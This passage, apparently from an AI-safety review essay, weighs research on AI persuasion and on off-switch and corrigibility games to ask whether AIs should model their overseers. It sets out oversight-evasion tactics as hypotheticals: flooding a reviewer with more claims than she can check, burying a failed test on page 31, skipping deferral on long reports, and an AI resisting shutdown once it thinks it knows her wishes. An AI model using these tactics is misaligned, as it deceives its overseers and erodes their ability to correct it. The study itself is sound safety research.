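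But the gain for the leading companies' models averaged only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar, leaving the predictor little to choose from. The predictor also didn't need a detailed model of the individual, since it could rely mostly on what tends to persuade people in general.

### Why the findings on personalization differ

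With the correction, the two sets of results conflict much less than they first seemed to. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, and their interval includes both a negligible effect and a very large one, so their result is compatible with a small benefit like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

The experiments also differed in how much the models could say. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. Its writing style was much the same with and without personal information, and they suspect that the information mainly affected which issues it raised. The models in the larger experiments could make many more points, so they may have had less need for personal information to choose among them. Similarly, a car salesman with time to mention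 thirty features can include fuel economy without knowing whether the customer cares about it, but that knowledge is useful if he only has time for two.

"Personalization" also means different things in different experiments. A psychological profile may help more with writing an advertisement than a person's age helps with arguing about immigration. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such differences explain some of the conflicting findings. None of these experiments tested what a model could do with a record of a person's particular mistakes.

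### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than seven other approaches did, including storytelling. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

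The claims also became less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 percent of all the claims as more accurate than not. But when the experimenters told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share was 62 percent, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling another model to make up facts produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion. Inaccuracy may just be a by-product of making so many claims.

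Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether volume also explains how well AI does against skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research political issues of their choice. The AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.1, still moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AIs' replies averaged 294 words and were almost instant.

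The experimenters then coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned far more than it affected their sense that the AI understood them. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from volume rather than better insight into the listener, though the limit could have affected the conversation in other ways too.

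People were also bad at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Volume could get bad work past a reviewer without any model of her. Suppose an AI's report contains *N* claims, a fraction *f* of them are false, and she has time to check *c* of them, chosen at random. The expected number of false claims that she leaves unchecked is

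(*N* − *c*)*f*

In the 2025 experiments, the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. An overseer who checked five claims would leave about 0.1 inaccurate claims unchecked on average. In the most persuasive conditions, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, and checking five would leave about five inaccurate claims unchecked. The AI doesn't need to know which claims the overseer skips, because there are too many for her to check them all.

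### Using what one knows about a mind

A model can also correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use that information, as most of the models in the baker-and-sailor word game did. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and whether paying for them was reasonable.

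The strongest models, including GPT-5, correctly answered more than 95 percent of the questions about what a person knew. But GPT-5, GPT-4o and several others scored at least 30 percentage points lower when predicting what the person would do. OpenAI's o1-preview did better than most, with 84 percent. Weaker models often scored far below the 50 percent they would have got by guessing, because they predicted that the person would act on information even after answering that the person lacked it.

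An AI with this weakness would be a poor manipulator. It might know that its reviewer hasn't noticed a flaw in an experiment and still expect her to reject the report because of that flaw, so it would underestimate how much flawed work she would accept.

But the weakness may be fairly easy to fix. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open models on the stories. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about what people knew correctly 99.4 percent of the time, but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. A reminder of the person's mental state raised this to 63.2 percent. Showing the model an answered question about the same story raised it to 66 percent, but made the model worse at judging whether the behavior was reasonable. The model evidently had some of the information it needed but didn't apply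 it reliably.

Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so the gap may have closed for them. Earlier models already differed from one another. *DialToM* (2026) tested whether models can use a profile of a speaker's mental state to forecast a conversation. An AI judge compared 50 pairs of written reasoning and found that Gemini 3 Pro checked the possible answers against the profile more thoroughly than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 ignored the profile altogether in five of its attempts. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a Claude model predicted its opponents' moves with an average error of 85 points, on a scale where strategic nuclear war is 1,000, and exploited the patterns it found. Its opponents were other language models, so this is weak evidence of how well it would exploit people.

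### Persuasion in MindGames

The game MindGames tests whether a persuader can find out what someone knows and wants, then use that knowledge to change their choice. The persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. To win, the persuader must reveal two of the missing facts and withhold the other two, because a target that learns everything will choose a proposal the persuader doesn't want.

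Talking at random rarely works. If a persuader states *n* facts at random, with repetition allowed, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance that neither harmful fact comes up, and the second is the chance that both helpful ones do, given that neither harmful one has. The product is highest at *n* = 6, where it is 7.5 percent.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared o1-preview with 124 people in the first version of its persuasion game. The target was a program that chose rationally from the facts it had and revealed what it knew and wanted only if asked. When the experimenters showed persuaders what the target knew and wanted, o1-preview won 78 percent of its games and people won 22 percent. When persuaders had to find this out themselves, people won 29 percent, while o1-preview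 did significantly worse and wasn't reliably better than chance.

OpenAI's later model o3 had the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues report that o3 won 65 percent of games when it was told the target's mental state and only 6 percent when it wasn't. It tended to reveal a lot of information after asking relatively few questions.

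But o3 did much better when people replaced the program. In a second experiment, with 152 participants, the experimenters told the targets what to value and paid them a bonus for choosing well. Even when o3 wasn't shown what the target knew or wanted, it won 51 percent of its games, compared with 34 percent for human persuaders, although the difference could be due to chance. It asked about the target's knowledge or wishes only 0.4 times per game. The rational program, given the same information as these human targets, would have made the choice o3 was arguing for only 2 percent of the time.

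o3 persuaded people without doing what the game was designed to require. One reason is that people volunteered what they wanted, and when two proposals seemed equally good to them, they may have gone along with the persuader, whereas the program always stuck with its first choice. People also weren't being fooled, since in the second experiment their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better 19 percent of the time. These results are evidence that an AI can persuade people without a detailed model of them, but weak evidence that it can manipulate them that way.

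In a third experiment, targets acted on their own preferences. o3 won 43 percent of 23 games when it couldn't see those preferences and 94 percent of 18 games when it could. This is the largest benefit from knowing a person's mind in any of these experiments, but the samples are small, and the difference is not statistically significant under looser rules for excluding games.

o1-preview and o3 were bad at finding out what a target thought but good at using that information once they had it. An AI doing research may already have much of this information from its reviewers' comments and published writing, so its situation may be closer to the version of the game in which the persuader can see what the target thinks. But the AI can learn much less from these sources about what a reviewer overlooks.

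### Laboratory tests of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence participants' views on public policy, on how to divide an investment between two funds, or on which of two dietary supplements to prefer. A control group instead read cards that favored one side. The researchers measured changes in belief, as well as actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

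Instructions to use manipulative tactics didn't always make the model more effective. On public policy, the model did better than the cards on most measures with or without these instructions, which made no significant difference. On investments, the instructions helped the model strengthen views that people already leaned toward. On supplements, the model changed more people's minds than the cards did only when it had the instructions, and without them it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

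The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. A company that tests its model on members of the public can't assume the result will hold for its own researchers.

Because the model was under orders to persuade, these experiments reveal little about whether it would try to influence a reviewer on its own.

### The lack of evidence on expert reviewers

Evidence about people who judge research for a living is scarce. The debaters in the 2026 experiments were experts, but the people they and the AI persuaded were volunteers from an online survey panel. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among volunteers who knew more about an issue. Hackenburg and colleagues put it at 5.4 points for people at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 points for people at the 25th. But a member of the public who knows a lot about immigration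 policy is quite different from a professional reviewer who is looking for errors.

The closest evidence comes from scientific peer review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomized experiment at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in which an AI gave optional feedback on 20,000 reviews. Twenty-seven percent of the reviewers updated their reviews, which became longer and, according to readers, more informative. Experts will evidently change their written judgments in response to an AI. But the feedback was meant to improve the reviews, and a sensible reviewer should accept good advice.

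The same paper reports that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR gave slightly higher scores than other reviews of the same papers, by about 0.14 points, and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1 percent. AI help may make reviewers more lenient, or more lenient reviewers may be the ones who use it. A 2026 experiment at ICML could better separate these explanations because it randomly assigned reviewers to different rules. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that 1,008 reviewers worked under a conservative policy on using language models and 912 under a permissive one, with 940 papers receiving reviews from both groups. Because the reviewers used AI as an assistant, the experiment doesn't test what happens when an AI tries to get its own work approved.

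None of these studies had an AI try to get an alignment researcher to accept flawed alignment research. The experiment by Wen and colleagues came closer, since student programmers with relevant skills judged an AI's work, but later criticism of the experiment's training code makes the results hard to rely on.

The political experiments also differ from research review in ways that could make a reviewer either harder or easier to persuade than their participants were. Most political questions have no answer that a participant could verify in ten minutes, whereas a reviewer can sometimes rerun the code, which should make a reviewer harder to persuade of something false. But the experiments used short conversations between strangers, and an AI researcher may work with the same reviewer for months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen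 from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading would matter less in research review than in an election campaign, because a reviewer's mistaken approval only has to last until somebody acts on it.

### What this means for the third premise

The experiments partly support the premise that an AI with a deep model of its overseers can manipulate them. A predictor of people's reactions made a small model considerably more persuasive, and o1-preview and o3 made good use of information about what a target knew and wanted when they could see it. But in ordinary conversations about politics, knowing more about the individual made very little difference to persuasion, and a large supply of arguments helped much more.

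These results are limited evidence against the premise, because the experimenters gave the models each person's age, party and opinion of a policy, which are poor guides to where that person's judgment fails. Knowing where it fails should matter more in research than in politics. When a reviewer can check any single claim, an AI that wants to deceive her gains a lot from knowing which claims she will check.

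The results are a bigger problem for the reverse of the premise, that an AI without a model of its overseers couldn't manipulate them. An AI that had learned from experience only that long, detailed reports get approved could still overwhelm a reviewer. This isn't always manipulation, since giving someone many true and relevant facts is normally just good argument. But if the AI makes more claims than the reviewer can check, and many of them are false, it is exploiting the limits of her attention, whether or not it has a model of those limits. She could reduce this danger by limiting the length of reports, much as the experimenters removed the AI's advantage by making it write like a human. But a model of the reviewer might then become more useful to the AI, because it would have fewer chances to persuade by volume.

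A direct test would have the same AI write up a set of flawed experiments at several lengths, with and without access to a reviewer's past verdicts. If the reviewer approved many more of the flawed experiments when the AI had access to her verdicts, and the increase was largest for short reports, this would be much better evidence for the premise than any experiment on voters.

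## How modeling overseers can make an AI safer

The experiments on persuasion were about how an AI might use knowledge of a person to influence her. An AI can also do harm by knowing too little about its overseers. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to tidy a folder of results, and it deletes the failed runs because no report mentions them. She wanted those runs kept so that an auditor could count them. An AI with a better model of her would have understood the instruction, or at least realized that she might object and asked first.

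An AI can influence people without modeling them. If it always describes one hypothesis first and at the greatest length, its readers may come to favor that hypothesis, and an AI with no model of its readers can't notice this.

### Shah's case for human models

In his comments on Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 essay, Rohin Shah agreed with them about manipulation but doubted that developers could make much progress without human models.

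Shah's point that an audit only makes sense if the AI knows something about people can be expressed in bits of information. Suppose the overseers want one of 1,024 designs, and someone who knew nothing about the overseers would consider each design equally likely to be the one they want. An AI that reliably produces the right design has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information about the overseers, whatever the source. Shah concluded that many of the risks in the essay would apply to any AI whose designs people would want to use.

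However, these 10 bits are about what the overseers value, so the argument is weaker against someone who objects only to an AI modeling the overseers' mistakes.

Another exchange under the essay suggests how knowing about people could make an AI more careful. Kumar and Garrabrant had worried that someone could extort an AI by threatening what it values. A commenter suggested that even an aligned AI might handle threats badly. Shah answered that any reasonably intelligent AI should know that people want it to be cautious about enormous decisions in unfamiliar situations. If it gave in to a threat without consulting them, it would knowingly do something they didn't want.

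In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah compared a plan that relies on human feedback about an AI's reasoning with one that keeps the AI from learning much about people. He guessed that the feedback plan was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He granted that a somewhat superhuman AI that knew little about people would be fairly safe, because it could hardly deceive them. But a far more capable one might want more resources, quickly learn about people to get those resources, and then turn against people. With the feedback plan, developers could at least hope that training had taught the AI to try to help. Garrabrant was much more pessimistic about whether overseers could tell an AI that was trying to help from one that was manipulating them.

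### The off-switch game

A model of the overseer can also give an AI a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

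0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human like this is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The proof depends on the human's decision carrying information about what is good for her. If only lightning could trigger the off switch, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it exposed.

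Real overseers make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula for a human who sometimes chooses wrongly. If she errs at rate *e* whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. When gains and losses are equal, as they are here, a robot that is inclined to act, and gives the action a probability *p* of being good, defers only if *e* < 1 − *p*, meaning it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

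Whether the AI defers depends on how reliable it estimates its overseer to be, and on which kind of error she makes. If she wrongly stops good actions at rate *g* and wrongly allows bad ones at rate *b*, deferring is worth 6 − 6*g* − 4*b*. If she never allows a bad action but stops 70 percent of the good ones, deferring is worth only 1.8, and the AI would act without asking her.

A more detailed model can also make an AI defer less. Suppose an overseer judges most reports perfectly but skims the fifth that are very long and does no better than a coin toss on those. An AI that knows only her average error rate, 10 percent, values deferring at 5 and always asks. An AI that knows she skims long reports values deferring at 6 for an ordinary report but only 1 for a long one, which is less than the value of acting alone, so it doesn't ask her about long reports. Its average result rises from 5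 to 5.2, but a fifth of its actions are no longer overseen. It could do better by sending her a shorter report, which would make deferring worth 6 again. The game doesn't include that option, but a good colleague would do this, and it requires the same knowledge of her habits.

### Why the robot might stop deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what she wants from that source, and then decide for itself.

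Yudkowsky and others raise a related objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because it is uncertain, but it can become less uncertain by observing people. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and if it expects to reach that point, it may have a reason to resist being switched off now. This might be acceptable if it had learned her wishes correctly. But if it has wrongly concluded that she wants short reports, it may treat her request for a longer one as one of her errors. A detailed model of her errors makes this easier because it gives the robot more ways to explain away her objections.

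Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm a programming mistake could do, using an example in which the AI has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of the cases with the error, the AI takes an action that lowers the human's payoff by 50, whatever she tells it. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey, she can get an average of 0.9. But hard-coding also fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the instruction works.

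Other results suggest that a richer model of what people value makes an AI more obedient. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders. A robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something she cares about. For example, if a car's model of its owner includes only speed and comfort, an order to take a slow, bumpy road past her mother's house will look like a mistake. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. Milli and colleagues also prove that when people give imperfect orders, a robot with an accurate model can serve them better than one that always obeys. But they recommend erring on the side of obedience, because real models won't be accurate.

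It also helps to model how a person chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an assistant that reads people's goals only from their behavior can hit a ceiling on its confidence. Suppose a guest is equally likely to be a vegetarian, who would order only the salad, or someone who likes salad and steak equally. If she orders the salad, the probability that she is a vegetarian rises to

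0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

and no higher, even if she never makes mistakes. But if she knows that the assistant is learning from her order, and would have chosen steak to show that she eats meat, the salad is much better evidence. To use it, the assistant has to model what she expects it to infer.

An AI may not fully defer even to a perfectly rational overseer if it knows things she doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an AI with code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. Both versions are equally likely for the computer and for the code. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and -1 on the new one, while new code is worth -5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. If the AI always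 asks, she can't tell which code she is approving, so her best policy is to allow it only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, she can safely make the decision alone. In research, the AI would have to give explanations she can follow, so it would need to know what she doesn't understand.

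The incentive to defer can also be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is 90 percent sure its user would like a certain hotel. Booking the hotel is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant confused "yes" with "no" a little more than 1 percent of the time, booking without asking would be better. Neth adds that an AI might not value the answer at all if it gives special weight to the risk of misleading evidence, or if it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly.

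All of this applies only to an AI that is unsure of its goal and treats human decisions as evidence about that goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AIs will by default treat their goals as settled and human intervention as mere interference. The paper allows that training could select against this, in which case the conjecture would apply only in new situations where the effect of training doesn't carry over.

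### Predicting influence in order to avoid it

Some methods model people to keep an AI from changing them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied systems that choose what to show a website's users. A system that maximizes long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

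To penalize such shifts, developers must first predict them. Carroll and colleagues trained a network on records of what simulated users saw and chose, then used it to estimate how preferences would change under a new recommender. They also estimated how preferences would change under random recommendations, which they call the "natural" shift. Their penalized system values each item by the sum of how much it appeals to the user's current preferences, to her initial preferences, and to the preferences she would have developed naturally.

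For example, suppose a steady supply of political videos raises a user's liking for them from 2 to 8, while random videos would have raised it to 3. Another political video then scores 8 on engagement alone, and its total across the three measures is 8 + 2 + 3 = 13. A more varied selection that scores 5 on each measure totals 15, so the penalized system recommends that instead.

In the simulation, the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 but raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. A system that looked only one step ahead also shifted preferences, but less. This supports the view that an AI can influence people without planning to. Carroll and colleagues warn that real users' preferences may change in more complicated ways. The penalty can also discourage harmless changes.

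In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove an AI's incentive to change people instead of penalizing the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if its proper condition is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Developers predict how the delicate part would develop if the AI took some default action. They then calculate the reward for each possible action as if the delicate part would develop that way whatever the AI did. The objective therefore excludes anything the AI could gain by changing the delicate part.

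In their example, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary AI pushes him in and takes the short path. An AI with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if he were still standing there, so pushing him gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one. (The example doesn't consider rescuing him.)

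This method may require less prediction than a penalty. In its simplest version, developers assume that the delicate part doesn't change. In a simulated recommender, this did almost as well as predicting how preferences would have changed. But an AI can still influence people as a side effect. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove.

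Neither method would clearly stop an AI from putting a failed test on page 31 because its reviewer rarely reads that far. The trick relies on her habit of skimming but doesn't change it, so there may be no shift in her preferences to penalize. If developers treated all her beliefs as delicate, the AI would have no incentive to write a useful report, because a report is useful only if it changes what its reader believes. They would have to let the AI aim to change some of her beliefs, such as her belief about whether an experiment worked, which is the one the trick distorts.

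### Whether the case for human models is circular

An AI that can predict its influence on people well enough to avoid it can also predict it well enough to exploit it. Carroll and colleagues' experiment illustrates this, although that wasn't its purpose. They used the same learned model of users to train two recommenders, changing only the objective, which included the penalty for one and not the other. Judged by users' initial preferences, the recommender with the penalty scored 5.61 and the one without it scored −1.24. The same problem arises when a predictor of a reviewer is connected to a program that writes drafts.

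Whether an AI can safely model its overseers therefore depends largely on its aims, which alignment research was meant to secure. If those aims had to be completely right first, the case for human models would be circular, because people would have to solve alignment before they could get this kind of help with it.

But the aims may not have to be perfect. An intent-aligned AI, for example, can be wrong about what its operator wants. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* suggests that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, may have a fairly simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small, fixed set of objectives is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a one-step version of Garber and colleagues' game. Carey wants shutdown to depend on one small verified part of the program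 rather than on everything the AI believes about human values. This work doesn't show developers how to give a neural network such aims reliably, but it makes the task smaller than full alignment.

Partial success at alignment, combined with other safeguards, can be enough to justify letting an AI model its overseers, even without certainty that its aims are good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detailed overseer model brings a benefit of 1 if the AI's aims are good and does harm of 20 if they are bad. Allowing the model is worthwhile only if the probability of good aims is above 20/21, or about 95 percent. If separate checks on the AI's work reduce the possible harm to 2, a probability above 2/3 is enough.

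The circularity partly returns when developers try to estimate that probability. They judge an AI's aims mainly by what it does in front of them, and an AI that can predict their judgments may be able to behave well in their tests whatever its aims are. Passing would then be weak evidence, as approval was for the transit designs. To avoid this, developers need some evidence that doesn't depend on judgments the AI can predict, perhaps from inspecting its internal activity.

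## AI systems designed not to model people

Some researchers have considered building AI that hardly models people, because an AI that couldn't predict its overseers' judgments couldn't tailor its behavior to their tests. Its good behavior would therefore be better evidence of its aims. Self-taught chess programs already work without modeling people, but they don't help with alignment.

### The behaviorist genie

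Bostrom calls an AI that carries out limited tasks on command a "genie". Arbital, an online reference work that covers alignment, defines a "behaviorist genie" as one whose developers keep it from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name refers to behaviorist psychologists, who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. A behaviorist genie might know that people leave a building when an alarm rings without knowing what they believe when they hear it.

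The restriction covers AI minds as well as human ones. The hope described on Arbital is that it would make several dangers less likely at once, including manipulation of the programmers, mind crime and runaway self-improvement. The AI would still understand physical objects and technology very well. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that it might be able to invent nanotechnology. Such an AI would be much like the engineer Yudkowsky described to Cotra. But developers would still have to solve most of the problem of making an AI accept correction.

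Arbital describes two families of designs. In one, the AI may be able to rewrite itself, but an internal check detects when a modeling problem is about to involve modeling a mind and passes the problem to one of the approved models. In the other, developers use only algorithms they understand, prevent the AI from improving itself, and choose its abilities so that it has limited ability to model people.

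The internal check would have to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model the many things that humans partly affect. An AI that designs a bridge has to predict the traffic on it, which depends on when drivers leave for work. A crude model of cars per hour may be good enough. But if the bridge is safe only when truck drivers obey a weight limit, the AI may need to know why they would ignore it. According to Arbital, it should be easier to stop the AI from modeling distant alien civilizations, because nobody has seen any, so leaving them out shouldn't distort the rest of its picture of the world.

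The restriction on modeling people also has to remain in place when the AI rewrites itself. An AI whose goal is accurate prediction might remove a restriction that makes its predictions worse, or build a second AI without it.

In the other family of designs, human monitors could review each new subject before the AI studies it, and never approve the manipulation of programmers. This would take a lot of vigilance. In an example on Arbital, an AI tries to set up a new model of humans once per second, so a monitor would have to judge 28,800 requests in an eight-hour day.

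In a comment on Arbital's entry, Paul Christiano wrote that designing AI not to model people wasn't worth thinking about until researchers had run out of urgent problems. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, which he thought would take a very well-coordinated world where all the reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed. He also doubted that the restriction would make AI much easier to control. If developers could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people, he would take this as a sign that something was deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

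Christiano's second objection is convincing if developers can find and fix whatever is deeply wrong with an AI. If they can't, they may have to choose between a faulty AI that understands them and one that doesn't. They are more likely to notice the faults of the second, because it doesn't know how to hide them.

### Kumar and Garrabrant's other reasons

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant asked safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without human models, alongside those that use them. Apart from independent audits, their main reason was that the first AGI may well contain mistakes, and the worst mistakes require information about people. The paper doesn't propose a design.

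Suppose developers mean to give an AI a limited task but accidentally build one that pursues its objective without limit, and they also get the objective's sign wrong. An AI meant to satisfy human preferences will then look for whatever people hate most, while one meant to solve puzzles will try to leave them unsolved. The puzzle AI might still do enormous harm, for example by taking resources people need, but it would have no particular reason to make anyone suffer and wouldn't know how.

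An AI that cares only about theorems would be much harder to extort than one that cares about what people care about, because someone could threaten to hurt people unless the second AI cooperated.

Kumar and Garrabrant thought the field was neglecting AI systems that don't model people. In 2019, nearly all the practical proposals, such as debate and iterated amplification, built human judgment into their basic setup, while work that avoided human models tended to be theoretical. Exceptions included research on how to interrupt an AI safely, measure its side effects or confine it. But a measure of side effects is most useful for an AI that acts in the real world, which probably needs to model people anyway. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that some results from research on human feedback might still apply if an algorithm supplied the feedback instead. For example, two programs could debate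 who is winning a game of Go, and a third could judge the debate by playing out the position.

"Thoughts on Human Models" argues that developers should decide early whether to use human models, because they should either model people very well or not at all.

They acknowledged two difficulties. Even if an AI could prove any theorem or build any object atom by atom, it isn't obvious how its owners would use it to bring about a future that people want. They would have to translate every task into an exact specification that doesn't depend on an understanding of people, and exact specifications usually leave out something people care about, as in the boat race. Modeling human thought may also be the best way to perform well at many tasks, in which case developers who avoid it will fall behind those who don't.

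Tasks also carry information about the people who set them, and Kumar and Garrabrant point out that this is true even of abstract puzzles. For example, physics examiners like answers that are round numbers, so an AI trained on thousands of exam questions may learn that 5 is more likely to be right than 4.873, which is a fact about examiners rather than physics. This reveals little about the examiners, and not which errors they overlook when they grade. But it could matter more if the people who set the AI's problems also judged its research.

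### STEM AI

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger reviewed eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. One of them was STEM AI, which developers would train purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect the network to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. Hubinger expected that an AI without complex models of human behavior would be much less able to trick people.

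He didn't think this would give the AI good aims. Almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable AI a reason to acquire resources, so he expected the best possible solver of STEM problems to be at odds with people. Developers would have to prevent training from producing an AI that pursued such goals, or make sure that the AI cared only about the problem it was solving. He thought this might be easier if the AI never modeled people, because modeling an agent may make a network more like an agent itself. But restricting an AI to thinking about STEM isn't quite enough, because STEM includes computer science, and an AI that thinks only about computer science could design another AI that thinks about people.

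Garrabrant and Shah discussed this plan in 2021, and both thought it was unlikely to work. Shah pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as proof that an AI can do some superhuman science without modeling people. But he would have bet against training one to reason well about science in general, because an AI can learn reasoning from people much more easily than it can discover it alone. Garrabrant hoped that developers could use something like the self-play that produces Go programs. They would look for scientific problems that a computer could solve by brute force with unlimited time, such as solving equations or finding a design that works in a physics simulator, and train the AI to solve them faster. A program could grade the answers instead of a person.

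Garrabrant wasn't sure that designing AI systems not to model people would be safer than close human supervision, but he wanted people to work on it because none of the other plans satisfied him.

### Telling honest thoughts from manipulative ones

By then, Garrabrant thought the 2019 essay had left out the strongest reason to avoid human models. He imagined that with twenty years of serious effort, overseers might learn to look inside a superintelligent AI and tell its thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or doing what its developers intended.

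It might be hard to tell from an AI's network whether it is modeling a person to help them or to deceive them. Suppose an AI is writing a long report for a reviewer, and a test has failed. It could hide the failure on page 31, or help the reviewer by putting it in the first sentence. Either way, it has to think something like "she rarely reads that far". Overseers who find this thought in the network learn that the AI models the reviewer, but not what it will do with the model. If they had forbidden the AI to think about people at all, finding the thought would be enough to show that it had broken the rule.

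Manipulative thoughts are even harder to monitor for when an AI also has many honest thoughts about its overseers. Suppose an AI has 10,000 thoughts about its overseers in a month, ten of which are manipulative. A monitor that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones will raise about 109 alarms, only nine of them real. The overseers will have to sort these using the same judgment that the AI may know how to fool. A monitor on a physics AI designed not to model people could raise just as many false alarms, but they would be easier to dismiss, because the overseers would only have to check whether each thought was about a person.

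Research in 2025 and 2026 supports the more hopeful half of Garrabrant's view. The probes and experiments on chatbots' user models, and Anthropic's work on how Claude Fable 5 represents its grader, suggest that researchers can sometimes detect that a network represents a person or a grader, and can change its behavior by altering that representation. Garg warns that a probe may be detecting only the topic of the text, but this is less of a problem here because a monitor for forbidden topics is supposed to detect the topic.

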